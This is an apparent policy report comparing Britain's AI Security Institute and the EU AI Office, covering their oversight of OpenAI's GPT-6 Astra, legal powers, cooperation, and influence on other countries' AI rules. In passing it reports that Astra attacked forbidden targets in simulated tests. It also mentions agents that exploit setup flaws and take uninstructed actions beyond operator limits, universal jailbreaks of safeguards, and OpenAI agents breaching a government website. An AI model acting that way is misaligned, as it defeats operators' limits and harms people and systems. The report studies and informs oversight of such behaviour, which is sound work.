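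| Date | What OpenAI had to do | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that Astra would | Notify the Commission | The notification is confidential, but the Commission has to list such models |
| By 20 August | Have a safety framework in place under the Code | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework; anything further it sent to the AI Office is confidential |
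| By 3 September | Give the AI Office a Model Report, or an interim one | The report is confidential; the system card covers many of the same subjects |
| By 24 September | Complete the report, if the first was interim | Confidential |
| 2 to 15 days after learning of a serious incident | Report it | No report about Astra is known |
| About March 2027 | Update the report, or sooner if something important changes | Not yet due |

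OpenAI already had models on the EU market, so it probably only had to update an existing framework in August. It could also have reused much of the system card in its Model Report, which must describe the same risks, tests and safeguards. OpenAI says its internal report on Astra's safeguards contains details too sensitive to publish. The Commission could demand that report, but AISI could only request it.

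The British tests may also have helped OpenAI meet its EU duties, because the Code requires signatories to use independent evaluators and give them enough time. OpenAI could cite AISI, Apollo, Irregular and the biosecurity group SecureBio as evaluators. It would find it harder to show that it gave them enough time, since both AISI and Apollo said their time had been limited. The AI Office had asked OpenAI about external evaluation in its August requests, ten days before the launch, so it was well placed to raise the time limits.

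AISI's September results did not require an incident report, because the attacks were simulated and harmed nobody. It is less clear whether they required an updated Model Report. A rate of 29.2% looks like important new information, but OpenAI could argue that it had known about the behaviour since AISI's first tests. Any discussion of this with the AI Office has stayed private.

ENISA had access to Astra by 10 September, but the AI Office had not announced an evaluation of its own by early December.

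### The two systems side by side

| | AISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before launch if the developer agrees; its time with Astra was short | Duties begin before launch and continue afterwards, but a model does not need approval |
| Legal force | None | Binding duties |
| Depth of access | Negotiated; for Astra it included raw reasoning and, in published tests, no cyber classifiers | Can extend to weights and internal systems, but no formal evaluation is known |
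| Risks covered | Those AISI chooses and has time to test; for Astra it published results on hacking, misbehaviour and monitoring | Four named risks and any other systemic risks, assessed mainly by the developer |
| What the public learns | Selected results, on launch day or later | Very little about individual models |
| Remedies | Advice to the developer, and warnings to government and the public | Orders to reduce risk, restrict or recall a model, and fines |
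| Exposure to political pressure | High: companies can refuse access, Washington can ask them to, and ministers can reorganise the institute | Moderate: the law protects its powers, but the Commission also handles trade with Washington |

Timing and remedies mattered most for Astra. AISI had troubling results before the release but no power to delay it. The Commission had that kind of power, at least once the model was on sale, but it had published no test of its own to support an order. The Commission could have used AISI's published results as grounds to open an evaluation.

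The AI Office has a smaller advantage in withstanding political pressure than its legal powers suggest. A White House request, like the one in September, would not excuse a company from its EU duties, but a binding American order could still keep a model from the AI Office.

### Flaws fixed after AISI's tests

The British government says AISI's work with developers leads to fixes before systems are in wide use, most prominently in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. OpenAI and Anthropic both said in September 2025 that they had strengthened safeguards after AISI found ways around them. These accounts are plausible, but they come from the government that funds AISI and from companies that benefit from looking responsive.

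AISI's own measurements are better evidence that safeguards improved. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safety rules on many subjects. The time they needed to find one rose about fortyfold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. But developers had other reasons to improve their safeguards, including pressure from customers and their own testers, so the improvement cannot all be credited to AISI. Even the best-defended systems are still vulnerable to universal jailbreaks produced by an automated attack that AISI announced in February 2026.

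AISI could make its influence easier to judge by publishing when it reported a flaw, when it was fixed and the result of a second test. Security researchers often release details of ordinary software flaws once a fix is available. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre have already studied how far that practice could apply to AI safeguards.

### Releases delayed or restricted

OpenAI says it slowed some internal work on Astra and limited the first release because of its own risk findings and the Hugging Face attack. That attack harmed another company and brought regulators' attention, so fear of regulation may also have played a part, though OpenAI has not said so.

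The best-documented case is the US government's June order, which made Anthropic withdraw two models. No comparable case involving AISI or the AI Office is public.

### Documents and practices produced by the AI Act

The AI Act's clearest effect has been on paperwork, such as the Model Reports that signatories to the Code must give the AI Office. xAI's decision to sign only the safety chapter is the best evidence that companies take the Code's commitments seriously. But the Act's effect on frontier developers is smaller than it looks, because OpenAI, Anthropic and others had already promised in Seoul to write safety frameworks. OpenAI still presents its decisions about Astra as applications of its own framework.

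The duty to publish a summary of training data gives a cleaner test, because anyone can check whether a company has done it. The more than 30 companies that received the August requests about these summaries had still not published them a year after the duty began, so the law alone had not been enough to change their conduct. If most of them publish summaries in the months after the requests, that will be good evidence that enforcement changed their conduct.

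OpenAI and Anthropic promptly told the Commission about their July incidents, but OpenAI had not filed the required report on RubyGems. These episodes came before the Commission could impose fines, so they are weak evidence of how companies will behave now that it can.

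## How the two bodies work together

By early December 2026, no agreement, joint test or regular exchange involving only AISI and the AI Office had become public. The two bodies seem to have good reason to cooperate closely, because they watch the same few companies and AISI's test results would complement the Commission's legal powers.

### Four ways to divide the work

The most detailed plan for their relationship is an Oxford policy brief from March 2025. Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Ahead*, described four levels of engagement:

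- Collaboration means that staff from both bodies work on one problem together. It suits urgent tasks that involve little sensitive information.
- Coordination means that each body adapts its own work so that the results are compatible and neither repeats what the other has done.
- Communication means passing on information without expecting the other body to change what it does.
- Separation means working apart, because the information is too sensitive, priorities differ or cooperation would cost more than it is worth.

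The right level of cooperation can vary within a single activity. The brief suggests that the two bodies could jointly test models already on sale, but should usually keep pre-release tests on national security threats to themselves. It also suggests that they agree who evaluates which systems and meet periodically to interpret the results. AISI could develop new testing methods, and the AI Office could turn established ones into standard procedures for regulation. The brief proposes starting with a memorandum of understanding (a written but usually non-binding agreement).

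Most of these ideas have left no public trace.

| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Memorandum between the two bodies | None public |
| Joint tests of released models | None by the two alone; both belong to the International Network, which has run joint exercises |
| Agreement on who tests which models | None public |
| Recognition of each other's results | None public |
| Channel for sharing incident reports | None public |
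| Researchers who rotate between the two offices | None public |
| Cooperation on technical standards | Under way between the EU and the UK generally |

Timing may be part of the explanation. When the brief appeared, the AI Office had not carried out any technical evaluations and was still looking for a lead scientific adviser, so it had little to offer in a joint test. Timing is a weaker explanation now that the office has an adviser, contractors and a unit for evaluating models.

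### The contacts on record

The best official evidence that the two bodies cooperate is a short passage in *EU-UK digital cooperation* (Niestadt, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament. The note reports that the EU and the UK collaborate internationally on AI safety through the AI Office and AISI. It mentions shared approaches to measuring advanced AI and contributions to the international reports on AI safety, but no meeting or project involving only the two bodies. Both bodies attended the first meeting of the International Network, the group of government testing bodies, in San Francisco in November 2024.

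The two bodies may well talk more than this suggests, since officials don't announce every call. But both have publicised closer ties with others than with each other. Thurnherr and colleagues report that the AI Office held a "technical dialogue" with AISI's American counterpart. In May 2026 AISI signed a memorandum with the Australian AI Safety Institute to share findings, work on testing methods and possibly exchange staff, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. A similar agreement between AISI and the AI Office would probably have been public too.

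Britain has also approached individual EU countries. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said the UK would work on AI security with "middle powers", naming France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). This gives AISI European partners that cannot fine GPAI providers.

No public record shows that AISI helped to write the Code of Practice. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs led the drafting, which involved more than 1,000 participants. Researchers based in Britain took part, including Marta Ziosi of Oxford, a co-author of the policy brief, but they did not represent the British government. AISI may have influenced the Code indirectly, through its published methods and the international scientific report, for which it provided the secretariat. Yoshua Bengio chaired that report and helped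 write the Code's safety chapter.

People and software also link the two bodies informally. The AI Office's lead scientific adviser comes from Oxford, and the chair of its Scientific Panel comes from Cambridge. The office can use AISI's Inspect software, which is free and available to everyone, without asking permission. Inspect may be the most useful thing AISI has given the office.

### What the AI Office may pass to London

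Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential information. The Commission can share such information abroad where necessary, but only with the "regulatory authorities" of countries with which it has a suitable confidentiality arrangement.

AISI may not meet either condition. No arrangement covering it is public, and it does not regulate anyone. The Commission could argue that a state body that tests models performs a similar function to a regulator, but a developer whose secrets had been shared with AISI would have a good case that the Act did not allow the disclosure.

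In May 2024 the Commission department that houses the AI Office signed an arrangement with Ofcom, the British communications regulator. According to Niestadt, the arrangement supports the enforcement of each side's law on online platforms, with plans for joint training, expert dialogues and studies. The Commission could sign a similar document with AISI to cover methods and public research, but this would not make AISI a regulator like Ofcom.

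The easiest way around Article 78 is to get the developer's consent. OpenAI, for example, could itself send its Model Report to AISI, or allow the AI Office to send it. A company might agree if sharing the report saved it from answering the same questions twice.

### What AISI may pass to Brussels

Developers reveal trade secrets when they give AISI access to unreleased models, and AISI could lose that access if it shared those secrets without permission. Thurnherr and colleagues add that sharing creates a security risk, because each extra recipient gives an attacker another place to steal the information from.

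Some of AISI's work also draws on intelligence. In October 2026 the UK and Canada agreed to share sensitive reporting on AI through their well-established intelligence-sharing route, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which reproduced the announcement. That route is the Five Eyes, a partnership of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that has no EU members.

The EU and the UK have had an agreement on protecting each other's classified information since 2021, so AISI may be able to share some of it with the AI Office. But the body that produced a secret normally decides who else may see it, so AISI could not forward American intelligence to the AI Office without US permission. The recipients would also need security clearance, and information that only a few cleared officials may read is of limited use in a case against a company.

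AISI must also consider its relationship with Washington. The Indian Express reported that AISI was working with the US government as well as the developers when Kanishka Narayan announced in October that it could test the latest models. Officials had just settled a dispute over access and would have reason to avoid a new one about passing results to a foreign regulator.

### When a voluntary disclosure could lead to a fine

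The hardest problem is that the European Commission, which the AI Office is part of, can punish companies that share information with AISI. If AISI found a way around an unreleased model's safeguards and told both the developer and the AI Office, officials could later ask why the company's Model Report omitted the flaw. The company might then become as guarded with AISI as developers reportedly are with the AI Office, and both bodies would learn less.

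The danger is real but smaller than it may seem, because the Commission can already use Article 91 to demand any information it needs from the developer, which could include a report that AISI sent to the company. A developer therefore can't rely on AISI's silence to keep written findings from the Commission. That silence mainly protects the informal part of the work, such as early versions and candid conversations that the AI Office would not know to ask about.

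A promise by the Commission not to use AISI's information for enforcement might reassure developers but would be awkward to keep. If AISI reported that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, officials could hardly ignore it. A workable agreement would more likely cover testing methods, general trends and findings the developer had agreed to share, with an exception for urgent dangers to the public. The exception would need to be clear in advance, so that developers knew the terms before handing over a model.

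### Could the AI Office appoint AISI to run a test?

The Commission can appoint independent experts to run an evaluation. Under Article 68(2), they must have expertise in AI, be independent of every provider of AI systems or GPAI models, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. None of these conditions excludes people or bodies from outside the EU. The experts can probably be organisations as well as individuals, because the implementing regulation of 2026 allows the Commission to find them through procurement, which is how it normally hires organisations.

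AISI easily meets the condition on expertise, but its independence is debatable. Although no developer owns it, it works with several and depends on them for early access to their models. A company that wanted to delay a test could cite these ties as grounds for an objection.

The greater obstacle is that AISI exists to inform British ministers. It also works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of an intelligence agency. Article 78 requires experts acting for the Commission to keep what they learn confidential. If AISI found during an EU test that a model had a serious hacking ability, it would have to withhold the finding from its own government or breach that duty. The Commission could permit it to share certain results, but only within the limits of Article 78.

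So the Act's text probably allows the appointment, but neither side has much reason to want it. AISI would be working for a regulator in a case that could end in a fine, which companies now trust it not to do. The Commission would depend on a foreign government for evidence against companies that government is trying to stay on good terms with. Hiring individual British academics, or a contractor that uses AISI's published methods, would give the Commission much of the expertise with fewer of these problems.

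### Using AISI's results without appointing it

The AI Office can use what AISI publishes without AISI's help, for example as grounds for investigating a systemic risk. It may also receive AISI's results in the Model Reports of developers that signed the Code.

An order to reduce a risk requires an Article 92 evaluation, and a test that AISI ran for its own purposes does not count as one, however good it is. The AI Office would have to repeat the test or appoint someone to do so, though AISI's method would still save it time.

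The Act does not require any particular kind of evidence for a fine, and EU courts are generally free to decide how much weight to give a document. The Commission could therefore cite AISI's finding that Astra attacked forbidden targets in simulations. But a company facing a fine has a right to see the evidence against it. OpenAI would want the transcripts and instructions behind the finding, and could point to AISI's own reservations about it. A court would give the finding less weight if AISI refused to release these details, but releasing them might teach developers enough to train their next models for the test.

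AISI's results are more useful to the AI Office at the start of a case than at the end. Officials can use them to decide which model to examine and what to look for, but the Commission needs evidence it can explain and defend on its own.

### What the November 2026 summit promised

On 20 November 2026, British and EU leaders met in Brussels and agreed to launch a digital partnership. The official text is the Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026), Council document 16174/26. According to Biometric Update's *UK rules out joining EU Digital Identity Wallet*, only one of its 72 paragraphs, paragraph 54, describes the partnership, and the intended launch is in early 2027.

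The EU-UK Summit Joint Statement commits the EU and the UK to launching a partnership, but AI safety is only a possible part of it. The partnership will operate "in areas that could cover" a list of subjects, among them "artificial intelligence, including AI security and safety", as quoted in techUK's *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?* Other subjects on the list include quantum computing, digital wallets and online safety. The paragraph on the partnership does not mention AISI or the AI Office, and it contains no promise to share test results, recognise evaluations or exchange staff.

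The leaders also spoke in the statement of cooperating on technology "while safeguarding our regulatory autonomy", and the partnership's structure was still undecided, according to ITPro's *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*. The reference to regulatory autonomy makes it unlikely that Britain will adopt the AI Act's rules through the partnership. The subject is politically sensitive in London, where Andy Burnham had to assure the House of Commons three days after the summit that the UK was not joining the EU's digital identity wallet.

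The British government gave other parts of the deal more attention. The Cabinet Office's *UK/EU Summit 2026* (2026) lists separate explanations of the agreements on food, carbon markets and young people's right to live abroad, but none for the digital partnership. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, from eight days before the summit, was more specific about AI. It names AISI and its partner, AI Norway, and proposes that they share best practice on testing, but it only commits the ministers to explore the idea.

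Canada's experience suggests that the partnership could take time to produce anything. The EU agreed a digital partnership with Canada in 2023, but the ministerial council that oversees it did not meet until 8 December 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025). Henna Virkkunen, who is responsible for the AI Office, co-chaired the meeting. A similar council with Britain would at least give ministers a regular meeting at which to propose a memorandum between the two bodies.

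Cyber security may offer a quicker route to cooperation. The EU and the UK have held a formal cyber dialogue every December since 2023, and the next was due in London in December 2026. AISI has published more on AI-assisted hacking than on any other subject, and much of what it knows is already public.

### How the AI Act reaches British companies

British companies can deal with the AI Office regardless of any partnership between the two bodies. A London developer that sells access to its model in Germany has the same duties under the AI Act as a French one. It also needs an EU representative, unless its model is open-source and poses no systemic risk. The representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years. A representative that believes the developer is breaking its duties must resign and tell the AI Office why.

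Most British companies build products on other developers' models, so different parts of the Act affect them. A firm in Manchester that sells a recruitment tool to a Spanish employer will have to meet the rules for high-risk systems from December 2027. The Act can apply even if the firm keeps the software in Britain and sends only the candidate rankings to Spain, because Article 2 also covers systems whose output people use in the EU. The Act does not cover a firm that sells only to British customers for use in Britain.

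Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where the AI Security Institute tests its models by agreement, but EU law sets the binding duties that Google must meet to sell frontier models in the EU. Companies in this position often apply the same safety procedures everywhere, so British users may benefit from the EU rules even though Parliament has not passed similar ones. But they have no right to that protection, and a Commission order to withdraw a model from the EU would not apply in Britain.

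### Whether the Act applies in Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland is part of the UK but follows many EU rules on goods so that trade with the Republic of Ireland needs no border checks. The Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement that sets this out, lists the EU laws that apply. The AI Act came later, so it was not on the original list.

Under Article 13(4) of the Framework, a joint committee of the EU and the UK must agree before a new EU law of this kind is added to the list. British ministers normally need the support of both unionists and nationalists in the Northern Ireland Assembly before they can agree. In March 2024 the Assembly failed to give that support to an EU law protecting the names of regional craft products. If the joint committee does not add a law that the EU considers necessary, the EU can take "appropriate remedial measures".

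The AI Act as a whole does not appear to apply in Northern Ireland, because no decision to add it to the Windsor Framework had been made public by early December 2026. At the November summit, leaders reaffirmed the Framework in a paragraph that did not mention AI. A developer therefore has no duties to the AI Office if it offers a model only in Northern Ireland, but it does if it also offers the model across the border in Ireland.

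There is a small exception, because the AI Act amends some older EU vehicle laws that are already on the Framework's list, and amendments to listed laws apply automatically. The amendments require the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes future technical rules for vehicles. They do not concern frontier models. The wider Act may still affect Northern Irish manufacturers, because a company that makes AI-equipped machinery for the whole island is unlikely to build separate versions for Northern Ireland and the Republic.

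## How their methods and rules reach other countries

AISI and the AI Office both influence countries where they have no authority. Other governments draw on AISI's expertise by copying the idea of a state testing institute, using AISI's software and taking its advice on measuring models. The EU's influence comes from its market, because a developer that wants to sell there has to follow the AI Act and may find it simpler to follow the same rules everywhere.

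Both kinds of influence are easy to overstate. Two countries may have similar rules because one copied the other, or because both drew on the same company policies or reacted to the same incident.

### Institutes on the British model

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the idea of a state institute for AI safety to the British taskforce of 2023. It groups the British, American and Japanese institutes into a first wave, and says that the British process leading up to the Bletchley summit heavily influenced all three. Each was a technical government body that worked on advanced AI and had no power to regulate.

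British influence is clearest in Japan, which founded its institute three months after the summit. The US announced its own institute in the same month as the UK, so American officials may have reached much the same idea independently. Later institutes varied more. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre, and France put more emphasis on innovation. The AI Office does similar testing work, but the EU started designing its AI regulations in 2021, before any of these institutes existed.

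In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count similar organisations in ten other countries and write that the UK often helped to set them up. Ten is probably a slight overcount, because the figure seems to come from the International Network, whose ten members include the UK itself and the EU.

### Agreements with other governments

AISI has also made agreements with individual countries.

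| Partner | Date | Main commitments |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 April 2024 | Joint tests, shared research, shared access to models, staff transfers |
| Canada | May 2024, renewed October 2026 | Compatible security standards, sharing of sensitive information, regular technical exchanges |
| Australia | 25 May 2026 | Sharing findings on what models can do, joint work on testing practice, possible staff exchanges |
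| Norway | 12 November 2026 | Exploring how to share testing practice and knowledge of advanced models |

AISI's blog also lists a research partnership with the French institute Inria from February 2024 and a joint statement with Germany from June 2026.

Only the American agreement includes a promise of shared access to models, and it did not prevent the dispute over access in September 2026. The other three mostly contain promises to share information. By its own terms, the Norwegian agreement, which the Cabinet Office published, creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law.

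The renewed Canadian partnership goes furthest towards common rules. According to the text reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, the two governments will work on "interoperable standards", so that each can recognise security practices developed under the other's standards. They will also explore coordinated evaluations. If several governments accepted the same evidence of safety, developers would have a good reason to produce it even where no law required it. The text gives no date for the standards and does not specify which practices they would cover.

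### Software that other institutes use

Anyone can download Inspect, AISI's evaluation software, so it has spread without any agreements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the US. They think it could become the standard tool for governments, testing companies and developers if the British government keeps funding its maintenance.

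In June 2026 AISI also released an Engineering Playbook, which describes the rest of the software and infrastructure behind its tests and links to any public code. AISI suggests that organisations starting from nothing could use it as a plan for "building their own AISI". This could save a small country years of engineering work, though it would still need access to the models and staff who can design tests.

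Governments that share testing software also have to agree on how to run the tests if they want comparable results. Two institutes could run the same hacking test in Inspect, one with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and the other with 100 million, and reach very different conclusions about the same model. Most of the work to agree on testing methods takes place in the International Network.

### The International Network

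The Network was founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The AI Office represents the EU, and France also takes part through its own institute. China, which produces many of the strongest open-weight models, is not a member.

After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The British government said the change reflected a renewed focus on the science of measuring AI. The new name also dropped the word "safety", as AISI had done earlier that year.

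The Network's narrower purpose probably makes it easier for members to stay. The US opposes international regulation of AI and the EU enforces its own AI rules, but both can discuss how many times to repeat a test. The Network's conclusions do not bind its members or any developer.

### The joint testing exercises

The Network's members have run three joint testing exercises on AI models. Britain, the US and Singapore ran the first in time for the founding meeting in November 2024. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, on general academic knowledge, its tendency to invent details when answering from a given text, and its performance in several languages. They ran the exercise as a pilot to find out whether institutes could run the same tests together, and did not judge whether the model was safe.

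The next exercise, in early 2025, examined whether English results hold in other languages. Singapore led the work on safeguards, in which members tried harmful requests on two open-weight models in ten languages. How well the safeguards worked varied with the language and the type of harm, and so did the reliability of the AI models that graded the answers. A country therefore cannot safely assume that an English-language test covers its own population.

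Members also tested whether language affects models' hacking ability. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, they translated cyber tests into Japanese and Korean. AISI ran Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, and a second set of tests from France. It made ten attempts at each task, each limited to 100 messages, which produced 800 samples for Cybench and 130,000 for the French tests. Members then used Inspect to study the transcripts. The European Commission contributed analysis of these AISI-run tests, as did Australia, Singapore and the US.

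In the third exercise, published in July 2025 and led by the UK, Singapore and Japan, members tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud, and how well they could carry out cyber attacks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) gives the exercise's purpose as building better, shared ways to test agents, so the lessons concern test methods more than the models' scores. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes the exercise as a step towards common best practice.

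The institutes learned a good deal about testing from these exercises, but the exercises have not produced a joint assessment of an unreleased frontier model. AISI and its American counterpart produced such assessments on their own in 2024, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Ten governments would find this much harder, because each additional one has to gain the developer's trust.

### What the Network published in July 2026

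In February 2026 the Network's members agreed on a list of key practices and open questions in evaluating models. NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US testing centre, also published the list, in *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*. In April Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said the country would use the Network's next meeting to publish best practice on evaluating models, Reuters reported.

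The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July and completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026). The guidance is for third-party evaluators, such as companies that test models for governments and businesses. It covers automated evaluations, in which software or another AI model grades the answers.

An evaluator should first decide what the test is for and define exactly what it measures. The evaluator should then choose benchmarks, which are existing sets of test questions, rejecting any that are too easy to separate the best models and considering whether a model might have seen the answers in training. The evaluator must grade every model the same way, but can vary the prompts if the aim is to find the most each model can do. Evaluators should also compare a sample of the automated grades with human judgements.

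The document shows whose ideas members have adopted. It builds mainly on an American guide, NIST AI 800-2. It recommends AISI's Inspect and a Singaporean tool, Moonshot, as sources of benchmarks, and cites AISI's work on grading long answers. The EU's Code of Practice has also reached this guidance, which non-EU governments helped to write, but only in a footnote noting that the Code requires evaluations to be reproducible and valid outside the test.

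The guidance leaves out the tests that matter most for frontier models: attempts to break safeguards, tests of how models tend to behave, and studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous. It also excludes agents, though it says many of its practices apply to them. AISI's cyber ranges and its simulations with GPT-6 Astra therefore fall outside the guidance's main scope. The Network began with the type of test that new evaluators are likely to run first, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says agents will get particular attention next.

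Several members published essays to accompany the guidance. Singapore wrote about testing finished AI systems, and France about what to prioritise when time and computing are short. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada argued for openness about how a test works, but not about details that could help an attacker or let developers train for the test. The essay lists the AI Office's safety unit as another contributor to the series.

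### From best practice to formal standards

AISI now wants to influence how developers build models as well as how others test them. On 12 October 2026 it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, three weeks after Andy Burnham told the UN that Britain would work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. AISI argues that models have improved faster than the methods for controlling them, and that risks now appear while developers are still building a model; its own incident in July was an example.

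In *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, Daws (2026) calls AISI's post technical guidance, which makes it sound more settled than it is. In the post, AISI identifies the practices it considers most urgent and explains how it plans to develop them with companies and others. It says the results "could later inform formal technical standards", but that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

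Best practice can still become hard to avoid if an official standards body adopts it, or if customers and insurers demand it. The EU's AI Act could have a similar effect, because it requires providers to use evaluation methods that reflect the state of the art. If experts came to regard an AISI method as the state of the art, the AI Office could expect providers to use it or something equally good. That would give a voluntary British method some legal force in the EU, though there is no public case of this yet.

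Britain has some support for this role. The Indian Express reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the BBC that Britain was well placed to help lead work on AI safety guidelines. Burnham has promised to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI's independence from the US and China could make it an honest broker. That argument is stronger for testing methods than for model access, because AISI still depends on American companies for that access.

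### The American centre's own priorities

AISI's closest partner, the US testing centre, has its own programme of work and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the name follows an executive order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications.

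On 16 October 2026, four days after AISI's post, CAISSI and two American security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. They advise developers to give agents as little access as possible, restrict them to an approved list of network destinations, and assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup. AISI had announced similar controls on 1 October, but ExecutiveGov traces the American practices to American cybersecurity frameworks and CAISSI's own experience. The two institutes therefore seem to have reached the same conclusion independently after that summer's incidents.

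The American document also defines an incident differently from the EU. Its definition covers an agent that takes significant uninstructed actions and breaks the limits its operator has set, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The definition does not require harm, so AISI's July incident would probably count, although AISI found no real-world harm. By contrast, most of the reporting deadlines in the EU's Code depend on serious harm or a security breach. A developer that followed both documents would have to sort its incidents in two ways.

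### The conditions for a Brussels effect

The EU influences other countries through the Brussels effect. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term for the EU's ability to set global rules through its market, without persuading other governments to agree. She sets out five conditions for the effect, and frontier models meet some better than others.

For EU rules to influence foreign developers, the EU market must be large enough that they will not give it up. The EU has about 450 million people, and most leading American developers have signed its Code of Practice instead of leaving. Market size matters less when a developer offers a model only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 in the US.

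The EU must also have the capacity to enforce its rules. It has the legal powers, but the AI Office is short of specialists and had announced no formal evaluation or fine by early December. A company that expects little scrutiny has less reason to change its practices in Europe, let alone everywhere else.

EU rules must be stricter than those elsewhere to spread to other countries, because a company that meets the strictest standard can usually meet the others too. The AI Act's penalties and power to have a model withdrawn are much stronger than anything in California's or New York's state laws. But signatories to the Code choose their own limits on risk, so the EU spreads a procedure more than a fixed level of safety.

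The EU's rules can reach companies in other countries only if those companies cannot escape them by moving. A developer that sells models in the EU cannot avoid the AI Act by moving its headquarters, but a model that is tested internally in a California laboratory and never released may fall outside the Act.

Finally, it must be costly to offer different versions in different regions. Training a frontier model is expensive, so a developer will rarely train one version for Europe and another for everyone else. If it filters the training data or protects the weights against theft to comply with EU law, customers everywhere benefit. Separating customers at short notice can also be hard, as Anthropic found under the American export controls of June 2026.

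However, a company with time to prepare can easily offer a model in some countries and not in others. A Brussels effect is therefore most likely for work that a developer does once for each model, such as evaluation and security, and least likely for duties attached to a sale, such as withdrawing a product from the market.

### Companies that apply EU rules worldwide

Bradford distinguishes companies that adopt EU rules worldwide from governments that write them into law. The evidence that frontier developers have adopted EU rules worldwide is mostly indirect. OpenAI and Anthropic use much the same safety procedures for all their customers, but they might well have done so without the AI Act, since both published safety frameworks in 2023, before it became law.

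The summary of training data is more likely to help people in other countries, because a summary on a company's website is as useful to an author in Brazil as to one in Belgium. But many companies had still not published theirs by August 2026. The confidential reports that developers send to the AI Office help people abroad much less.

### California, New York and South Korea

Three laws outside the EU can be compared with the EU's rules for frontier developers. California's Senate Bill 53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027.

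| | EU | California | New York | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute that brings extra duties | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | At least 10^26, with further criteria |
| Main safety duty | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life |
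| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | No fixed deadline |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

In both American states, the main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The compute thresholds also differ, so a model that took 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train would be subject to systemic-risk duties in the EU but would be well below the threshold in the other three places.

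California's law and the EU's Code both protect whistleblowers and have developers write their own safety frameworks. But *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) traces the law's approach to an expert report that California commissioned. The paper describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to verify the companies' claims. Developers were already writing safety frameworks, so the Code and the California law could both have grown out of that practice without either copying the other.

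California also directly regulates developers' internal use of their models, while the extent to which the AI Act covers such use is disputed. The state requires large developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

California's influence on other states is better documented than the EU's. Singer and colleagues write that California's law inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, before California's became law, but Governor Kathy Hochul had it rewritten to follow California's more closely.

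The South Korean law resembles the AI Act more broadly. It has special rules for "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care and hiring, much like the EU's high-risk category, and it requires some foreign companies to appoint a local representative. These strong similarities do not by themselves show how much Korean lawmakers took from the EU, and the penalties are very different. The largest Korean fine would be trivial for a frontier developer, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

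### Australia and Norway

Australia plans to go further than any of these laws in one respect, by creating a dedicated regulator for frontier AI. On 10 November 2026, its government announced that developers operating there would have to manage security and serious risks, allow independent evaluations, publish safety frameworks and report incidents quickly. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet published a draft law or said which models the rules would cover or when they would start.

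The list is close to what signatories to the EU's Code commit to, but the clearest immediate cause was an attack in Australia. On the same day as the list, the government released the recommendations of a review into how OpenAI agents had got into a government health website. It called OpenAI's disclosure of the incident inadequate.

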